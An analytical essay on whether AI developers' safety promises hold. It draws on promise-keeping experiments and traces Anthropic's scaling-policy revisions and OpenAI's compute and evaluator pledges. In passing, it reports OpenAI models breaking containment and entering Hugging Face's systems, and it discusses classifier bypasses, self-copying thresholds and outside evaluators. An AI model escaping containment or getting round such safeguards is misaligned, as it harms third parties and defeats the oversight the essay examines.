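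The form of the promise seems to matter too. When Charness and Dufwenberg later let B send only a ready-made promise or none, the promise had little effect. Stock phrases about safety may also have little effect, though these experiments did not test corporate policies.

Players might also have behaved well because the experimenters could see their choices. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, a published reply to the original paper, tested this by repeating the experiment with a procedure that hid each player's choices from the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

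Keeping a promise in this game cost B $4, while Tarn would give up $40 million by waiting for its filters. The students who gave up $4 for a stranger may have been willing to break their promise for much less than $40 million, and we can't tell from the experiment how much it would have taken.

### Promises inherited from someone else

Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others. In their model, B's guilt depends on τ, the probability that B thinks A puts on a roll. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so a B who keeps the money disappoints her by 10τ dollars. If B would pay γ dollars to avoid disappointing A by one dollar, B rolls when

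14 − γ × 10τ < 10

or when γτ is greater than 0.4. Bs' average guess about what As expected was 46% without messages and 64% with them. At the first figure, B must care about A's disappointment at a rate of at least 87 cents on the dollar to roll. At the second, 63 cents is enough.

People may instead want to keep their own word, whatever the other person expects. If so, they should feel much less bound by someone else's promise. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this with 192 students in Jena, Germany. They exchanged messages in pairs before they knew which of them would face B's choice, this time in euros. The computer then picked the decider and, in half the pairs, gave her a new partner. She knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner did not know about the switch, and so had the same reason as before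 to expect a roll.

In 2019, researchers in Rome added the same switch to the Santa Barbara game, with 226 students and messages that went only from B to A. The table covers deciders who had promised their first partner that they would roll.

| Whom the decider faced | Rolled in Jena | Rolled in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The partner she had made the promise to | 73% | 74% |
| A new partner who had received someone else's promise | 54% | 70% |
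| A new partner who had received no promise | 52% | 59% |

In Jena, a promise inherited from another decider had almost no effect. Deciders knew it had raised their new partner's hopes, but they rolled about as often as they did for a partner who had received no promise. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. In Rome, people kept a stranger's promise almost as often as their own, which fits the guilt explanation better. Another experiment, which changed the probability of a switch, supported Vanberg's conclusion.

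The messages may account for the difference. In Jena, the students wrote back and forth and either could have ended up making the decision, so their promises resembled a deal between two people, which a newcomer had no part in. In Rome, only B could make a promise.

Suppose Tarn's head of safety tells a government agency that it will see the test results before any release, and then resigns. Her successor finds the emails and knows what the agency expects. If she behaves like the students in Jena, she will treat the agency much as she would if nobody had promised it anything. If she behaves like those in Rome, the promise will keep most of its effect. A published safety policy is a one-way message, so it is perhaps closer to the Rome experiment, while an understanding reached in negotiation is closer to the one in Jena. So the informal assurances that officials work hardest to obtain could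 be the ones that staff turnover weakens most. This is speculative, since it rests on a contrast between two groups of students.

Neither experiment includes an employer. A real successor takes over a job along with its obligations, and her managers may insist that she honour them or may have hired her to change course. People who make pledges do leave. Both leaders of one OpenAI safety team left within a year after the company pledged computing power for the team's work. The agency's easiest precaution is to ask the successor to repeat the promise herself, because in both cities nearly three-quarters of people kept their own promise to the person they had made it to.

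### What the other side expects

Switching partners separates the person who made a promise from the person who received it. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) wanted to change the recipient's expectations while keeping the two paired. They recruited 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One player, the decider, wrote to another, who could then opt out, leaving each of them with $2, or stay in. If he stayed in, the decider could give him up to $12, losing $1 for every $3 he received.

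A random device then determined whether she could give anything. Both players knew whether the device was reliable, with a 5/6 chance of letting her give, or unreliable, with a 1/6 chance. A recipient who fully trusted a promise of $12 would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The researchers asked each decider what she would give under each device if it let her. Her promise and options were the same in both cases, and only the recipient's expectations differed.

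Deciders who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 when the recipient had reason to expect a lot and $6.48 when he had reason to expect little. The difference is small but statistically reliable. Among deciders who had sent only chat, or nothing, the recipient's expectations made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer infer that people feel responsible for expectations they created themselves, which would also explain why Vanberg's deciders ignored hopes that someone else had raised. The evidence for their inference is weaker than the evidence for the 60-cent difference, because deciders chose whether to promise, and those who did may be more prone to guilt in general.

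Each person made both decisions, and some may have given different answers simply because the researchers asked twice. Other researchers found similar results when they gave different people different devices.

Ederer and Stremitzer advise people who receive a promise to remind the promiser what they expect. For example, a hospital could write to Tarn's chief executive in April to say that it had planned its own checks around the filter rule. By the same logic, a company that labels its safeguards "non-binding" lowers expectations and may feel less obliged to maintain them. An effect of 60 cents would hardly decide a major release. But the players were anonymous and would never meet again, and people who deal with each other for years may care more about each other's expectations.

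In all these games, the person who feels the guilt also makes the decision. Tarn's directors never spoke to the hospitals, and they may feel no more bound by what a colleague told the hospitals than the deciders in Jena felt bound by a stranger's promise.

### What leaders lose by backing down

A company may keep a promise because it fears the public reaction to breaking it, even if nobody there would feel guilty. The best-known experiments on such reactions concern presidents and military threats. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) had a national sample of American adults read about one country invading another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage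 points higher after the empty threat.

The penalty was larger the further the president had escalated before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active citizens. Tomz found preliminary evidence that people worried about the country's or the leader's reputation abroad. But some respondents may have disliked the threat itself, and would have marked the president down even if he had carried it out.

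Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not compare the political penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A president who loses 16 points by breaking his word will still break it if keeping it would lose him 20, so a survey that measures only the penalty for backing down can't predict what he will do.

Inconsistency also bothers some people much more than others. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) used trade agreements to test whether audiences care more about a leader's consistency or about the policy itself. People with no view on trade reacted strongly to news that their leader had broken an agreement, while people who were already for or against trade reacted little. Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the results of this line of experiments as "somewhat mixed". Scholars who examined historical crises found no case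 in which a public that preferred restraint punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

If Chaudoin's result carries over, Tarn's promise would add less to public disapproval of an early release than Tarn's critics might hope. People who fear the model would object to the release anyway, and people who want it would forgive the broken promise. The added disapproval would come mainly from people with no opinion about filters, who are the least likely to be following the story.

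### Companies that contradict their own standards

The experiments closest to the case of an AI developer concern corporate responsibility. In *Corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) showed consumers a company's statement of its standards and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Consumers saw the company as more hypocritical and thought less of it. The effect was stronger when the statement came before the conduct than when the company issued it afterwards in response. A safety policy always comes before the conduct it governs, so a lab that breaks its policy is exposed to the stronger effect.

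The same researchers found that a company could reduce the damage by preparing people for bad news. Developers do something like this when they write that their plans may change. Such warnings are honest, but like an amendment clause, they make departing from a promise less damaging to the developer.

Consumers treat some contradictions differently from others. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs (2020), in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, distinguish between perceptions of hypocrisy based on deception and those based on mere inconsistency. Lewin and Warren (2024) describe a theory that people will judge a company more harshly for conduct that suggests an ulterior motive than for falling short of a goal. On that theory, people would judge Tarn more harshly for lobbying against a law that required its filters than for finishing them a month late.

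Survey respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion, so evidence on purchases is more useful. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combines two experiments with data on 3,308 firms over ten years and reports that consumers buy less from firms that claim to be responsible when they aren't. The sales data show that the effect isn't confined to the laboratory, although hypocritical firms may also differ from others in ways that hurt their sales. But a hospital that has built its software around one developer's model can't switch as easily as a shopper can.

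People also seem to hold companies to a lower standard than individuals. In *A Person-Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception*, Haran (2013) studied how people judge breaches of contract by each and found, in the words of his subtitle, that corporations "can get away with breaking contracts but individuals cannot". If the same is true of safety promises, Tarn's researcher would face more blame for staying after she had promised to resign than Tarn would for releasing the model early. Her promise about her own conduct might then be more reliable than Tarn's promise, even though Tarn's matters far more to the public.

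Haran compared blame after a breach, not trust beforehand. An experimenter could measure trust by showing people the sentence "we will not release the model until the filters pass", signed by a researcher in one version and by her employer in the other, and counting how many would bet money on the promise being kept.

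## Anthropic's scaling policy as staff described it and as it was written

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, many readers concluded that the company had committed to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Some employees described the policy the same way. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. Critics said it had broken a promise, and the man who led the rewrite replied that he had never thought the commitment was a good idea.

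### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

The policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the American government's biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what people could find with a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing it. Anthropic could release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

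Anthropic wrote in its scaling policy that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and it set its warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company had to stop training while it worked out whether the warning was a false alarm. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

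The board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level. But in an "extreme emergency", it might loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it.

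Ordinary competition didn't qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out moving a model to a lower level merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it "acceptable for ours to". So it was correct in 2023 to read the policy as a commitment to pause whatever competitors did, but not as a permanent one, because Anthropic could change it through the amendment procedure.

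### What employees said in public

Staff members' public statements stayed fairly close to the policy's text. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he was "delighted that Anthropic has formally committed" to the policy. The company's own wording was slightly softer. In its announcement, which a reviewer of the same post later quoted, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

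Anthropic also compared the policy to the testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before they sell a product. Regulators set many of those tests and a manufacturer can't amend them, so the comparison suggested something more binding than a voluntary policy. But the company said in the same announcement that its board could approve changes to the policy.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended scaling policies in a public essay. When someone claimed that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, he answered that it had. He also argued that such policies would reduce risk mainly by becoming regulation. Both he and Hatfield-Dodds described the text accurately, but listeners still had to keep in mind that the board could change it.

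### The dispute over advancing the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models then available. This surprised people who believed the company had promised never to advance the frontier of AI capability. They included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, who had talked to Amodei. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled talking to Amodei in October 2022, almost a year before the scaling policy, and coming away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. He thought the releases of the first two Claude models had fit that description.

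There is little written evidence that Anthropic promised to hold back on advancing AI capabilities. Critics mostly cited a line from a company blog post, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities". That line expresses a wish, and people often act against their wishes when they have other reasons. Some employees later said in conversation that holding back had perhaps been a strategic priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

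Some of Anthropic's defenders thought its critics were treating a passing remark as a promise. The critics replied that several careful people had formed the same impression over several years, that it had helped Anthropic, and that the company had not corrected it. Moskovitz and Branwen spoke to Amodei separately, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that he described some such plan. It is much weaker evidence that he promised to stick to it, because people recalling a conversation years later may not remember whether the speaker said "we plan to" or "we will".

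### Habryka's account of private conversations

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports people working on AI safety. He says he asked many Anthropic employees about the company's apparent promise not to advance the frontier, and many of them denied that the company had broken it. He also says employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They told him that the policy, unlike any vaguer assurances he might have heard before, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

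He doesn't remember anyone telling him that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. At most, employees said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more about what made one effective.

Habryka published this recollection after the 2026 rewrite, without naming the employees or quoting any messages. He had criticised the company for years and may remember the firmest statements best. But he made an exception for Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, and called his comments on the subject clear and consistent. Someone who wanted only to discredit Anthropic would probably not have singled him out for praise. The account also fits Anthropic's public texts, which used the words "commit" and "binding". It is therefore probably a fair picture of how some staff talked.

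It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended. A dozen employees who had all read the same policy may amount to a single source, like the twelve researchers who had all heard the same staff meeting. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he could not recall encountering such promises himself.

If the employees did compare the policy to Odysseus being tied to the mast, the comparison was a poor one. Odysseus told his crew to ignore him if he begged for release, but Anthropic's directors could release the company from the policy whenever they agreed to.

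### Nine versions

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Anthropic commits to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | A wider escape clause; signs of self-copying lead to further tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance |
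| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security requirements cover fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No general commitment to pause; new Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Trust may request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
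| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | A revised threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports |

The commitment had become conditional well before 2026. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post that gives their own views. They write that the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate. The 2023 text had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in something close to a global emergency.

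Anthropic put this clause in a footnote. At the top of version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Habryka has argued that the company presented the policy as unconditional. He is right about version 1.0, but from October 2024 he is right only about the summary, not the whole document.

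### May 2025

The policy's most important test came when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company had no proof that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, but it couldn't rule that out, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025. These included classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and Claude's answers for dangerous content.

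Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy. According to Karnofsky, who was advising on the policy at the time, engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked and decided who could have an exemption. He says the companies that resell Claude had to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy.

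He also says he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. This makes his claim about the policy's influence more believable, since he isn't using it to prove the policy succeeded. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had accepted a lasting expense because of a written rule that it could have argued did not apply.

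Eight days before it activated the safeguards, however, Anthropic had narrowed one of the requirements. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for or under the control of a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote. It reasoned that amateur weapon-makers could cause a catastrophe only if many people had an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the classifiers than through theft by an employee.

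Critics answered that "sophisticated insiders" might include much of the technical staff, because the term covered anyone with access to systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Hackers also commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop criminals either. The critics mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic had met the old requirement. If it hadn't, the amendment saved it from breaking its own policy. But it might have met the requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it thought the narrower rule was sufficient, but not why it made the change that week.

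Anthropic has relaxed other rules shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it committed to defining the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, seven weeks before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, though the same update added some higher thresholds. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

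Part of the explanation is surely innocent, since people examine a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it, and Anthropic still published the sabotage report it had promised for Opus 4.6. But the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described would produce the same pattern, and outsiders can't easily tell the two causes apart. In either case, they should expect a rule to be least stable just before following it becomes burdensome.

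### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever it could not keep the risks acceptably low. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it no longer promised to achieve alone the security needed to stop governments from stealing a model, and instead recommended that security to the whole industry. It also removed the requirement to make an affirmative case that it had controlled the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job.

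In return, Anthropic promised more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, where it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. It sets itself public goals in the Roadmap. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

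An appendix still contains some commitments to delay models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the current version, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument for safety. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. The first condition will rarely hold while several companies are close together at the frontier.

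The company gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the tests turned out to be too ambiguous to persuade anyone. It also said that the federal government had put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that some of the protections needed for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

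Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. In 2023 it had refused to let rivals' conduct excuse its own risks, but by 2026 that conduct was its main reason for not promising more.

### Two explanations

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. On the day of the rewrite, he published a long defence of it and said that the views in it were his own, not the company's. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success.

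The company mostly attributed the change to disappointed hopes, whereas Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. He doesn't think that unilateral commitments to pause "were ever a good idea", and wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making them. He thinks the policies had other purposes from the start: to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that the law could later require, and to help people agree about the risks.

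According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He wrote that under the old rules, staff would constantly have had to argue either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. He preferred a system in which they could report a high risk without triggering a shutdown that he thought would do more harm than good.

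Outsiders who want to know what Anthropic has committed to should rely on the company's text and announcement, because Karnofsky was not speaking for the company. But he is a better source on how the old policy worked internally. He spent more than a year on it, and he admitted that a safety rule was putting pressure on the people who assessed the danger. This admission is more credible because it goes against the interests of someone so closely tied to Anthropic, although he also needed it to justify his rewrite of the policy.

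Karnofsky's account of what everyone intended in 2023 is less reliable, since he gave it after the commitments had become inconvenient. The documents support part of it. METR's original description of scaling policies included an escape clause in case careless developers raced ahead, and Karnofsky recommended similar clauses in his earlier writing. But Anthropic left that clause out of its first policy. His recollection is therefore good evidence of what he wanted, but not of what the company told the public.

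Karnofsky believes that both explanations are honest, and they overlap a good deal, but they lead to different predictions. If the political climate was a main reason for dropping the commitment, Anthropic should be willing to restore something like it when governments start to act, but if the commitment was a design flaw, Anthropic would not restore it just because the political climate improved.

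### Is a changeable promise a commitment?

Habryka's main objection, which applies to every version of the policy, is that a company has not committed to pausing under certain conditions if it can change those conditions at any time. In the end, the decision depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, a condition they had never written down. He thinks the company should have told people that the policy was an internal document that it was publishing for transparency and might change.

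Hubinger answered that Habryka was attacking a claim he had never made, that the text would stay the same. He had said that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause, which it did. He added that people should now expect less from such policies, because he had always thought they would work mainly through regulation, which had become very unlikely.

Hubinger's defence is sound as a reading of his own words, but it is little help to anyone who had asked about the policy because they wanted to know what Anthropic would do.

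Karnofsky rejects the idea that the company can revise the policy at any time. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. That shows the policy was hard to change from inside the company, and makes it less likely that the rewrite was a sudden response to one model. But Habryka's objection still holds in a weaker form, because although the change took a year of staff time and drew some public anger, nobody outside Anthropic could stop it.

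Another critic accepted that the policy would change but had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not abandon the principle that danger above a certain level would lead to a pause. The critic wrote that some people had made career decisions because of that principle. Karnofsky replied that he would never have agreed that only the details would change, since a new kind of policy was bound to need major revision. The 2023 text supports the critic, because Anthropic wrote there that it expected most updates to be incremental.

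Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because a commitment that a company won't follow gives it a reason to understate the risks, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. But they acknowledge that the old commitment raised the reputational cost of releasing a dangerous model, and that a Risk Report with alarming conclusions won't provoke the same reaction as a broken promise. Outsiders can now predict Anthropic's behaviour more accurately but have less influence over it.

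### What Anthropic did after the rewrite

Anthropic has not amended the policy since July, but it has met some of the new, non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6, almost three months ahead of the target date, it finished an automated system for finding ways round its classifiers. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had said in February that it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, but the company itself judged whether the goal had been met.

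Anthropic took a larger step in November. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It could extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he didn't present it as required by the scaling policy. Version 3.1 of the policy had only made explicit that Anthropic was free to pause.

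Nine months after giving up its general commitment to pause, Anthropic voluntarily held back a model for six weeks. That is a small fraction of the years that Karnofsky thought the old rules might demand, and Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of the policy rewrite, that the company had decided never to slow down. It also shows how much now depends on the judgement of a few executives, because nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy's text, and skipping it would not have breached the policy.

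### The text, the staff and the listeners

The 2023 text deserves little of the blame for the misunderstanding. Anthropic put the rule, the exception and the amendment procedure in one document that anyone could read. Its forecast that most updates would be incremental was also accurate, though it gave no warning of the update that mattered most. The versions of October 2024 to May 2025 are harder to defend. Anthropic advertised a commitment in the summary and qualified it in a footnote, and it must have known that far more people would read the summary.

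Hatfield-Dodds and Hubinger said nothing false about the policy in public. If Habryka's memory is accurate, some of their colleagues went further in private and vouched for a rule that only the board controlled. Those colleagues could truthfully have said "that is our policy, and we'll tell you if it changes". But they were repeating the company's own language, and its leaders were in the best position to correct them. Williams and Freund write that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression". The leaders therefore bear more of the responsibility than the employees who talked to Habryka.

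Listeners who expected Anthropic to pause had good support in the written policy, at least until October 2024, but they misjudged how long the rule would last. Some of them had asked early on what would stop the company from changing the policy. They can fairly complain about the answers they got, but they can't say the amendment came as a complete surprise. People who believed that Anthropic would never advance the frontier had much less evidence. Moskovitz could have asked Amodei to put that restriction in writing before he invested.

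## OpenAI leaders' pledges compared with what the company did

Unlike the Anthropic employees who vouched for the scaling policy but had no power to keep it in force, OpenAI's leaders could carry out most of what they promised by giving instructions. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI has so far delivered much less than either pledge suggested. But in the same month as Altman's pledge, it dropped the planned release of a model that had done badly in alignment tests.

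Three chosen cases can't show how often OpenAI keeps its pledges. Journalists investigate broken pledges and surprising decisions but rarely cover pledges that a company quietly keeps. Even if two of three randomly selected pledges had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The cases are more useful for studying how pledges fail and how outsiders find out.

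### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company pledged to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years. Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, led the team with Jan Leike, and both signed the announcement on the company's website. The pledge was therefore official, and unlike most promises about safety, it specified an amount and a time period.

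Less than a year later, about six people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it close to 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team received a much smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

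The people who signed the pledge had to ask other executives for the chips. The sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its allocation. He stopped directing the team's work after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned. Five of the sources said the chip shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start.

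The sources all spoke anonymously, and some may have resented how OpenAI had treated the team. But they took a risk by talking, because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They also disagreed about when the trouble began, which makes it less likely that they had agreed on a story. Only OpenAI had the complete figures, and if it had met the pledge, it could have settled the dispute by publishing one number.

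The pledge's wording was ambiguous, and one source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 200 a year later. If the team was due 20 units every year, it should have received about 10% of the company's total in the first year. If it was due 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, it should have received 2.5%. If OpenAI could leave most of the 20 units to the fourth year, one unit, or 0.5%, might have been enough in the first.

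In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its actual share was between 1% and 2%. In this example, that would be a flagrant breach if the team was due 20 units a year, a smaller one if it was due 5, and no breach if OpenAI could postpone most of the total. It is hard to believe that OpenAI meant to allow such a delay. It announced the figure to show how seriously it took the problem, and it disbanded the team of about 25 after ten months, when, on that reading, it would still have owed nearly all of the computing power.

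OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him in public and described their approach to safety, which emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical work about future ones. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, as it had said in July 2023. The 2023 pledge was actually narrower, because it was for research on controlling systems that didn't yet exist. "Safety efforts" can also include testing and filtering products about to go on sale, which OpenAI would have to pay for anyway.

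This pledge apparently had little effect on how managers divided the chips each quarter, even though OpenAI made it as a company. An outsider might have expected a company pledge to be more reliable than an executive's passing remark. A reserved computing budget that only the board could cut would have protected the team better.

### Altman's promise to evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and promised them desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They would be able to publish their key findings, including what access they had and hadn't received, without Anthropic's editorial control. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Altman supported the plan within hours. He promised on X that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

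Until then, developers had mostly shown outsiders finished models shortly before release. OpenAI had recently seen the weakness of this arrangement when its models broke containment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development, and that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access".

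Altman's promise had no date and named no evaluators. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says TechCrunch repeatedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic who would come, when, how many and what they could publish, but neither would say. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that outside experts set out their own conditions for embedding evaluators in the two companies, in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

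OpenAI became less specific over the next ten days. Altman had promised desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. On September 22 the company announced that outside groups would be able to assess models during training. It said only that it might bring them into its offices for the most sensitive work, which it had done before. It was talking to METR and Redwood Research, both of which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that it named no partner and set no terms of access.

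OpenAI published a second document that day, by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. She wrote that assessors should be able to "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. She asked them to check OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity) and whether staff had followed the conditions in them. But under her principles, a developer would get time to fix problems before assessors published them and could ask for redactions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Both conditions are reasonable when a report could help attackers, but they made the right to publish weaker than the one Altman had announced.

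Anthropic moved faster, but its choice of evaluator raises a different problem, a possible conflict of interest. Within a week of Amodei's pledge, it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and said it would pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which did not yet exist. Even with excellent access, Accenture may hesitate to publish bad news about such a large client.

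### The White House accord

OpenAI made another promise about outside scrutiny in September by signing "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. President Trump published the accord on September 29, when he hosted AI executives at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

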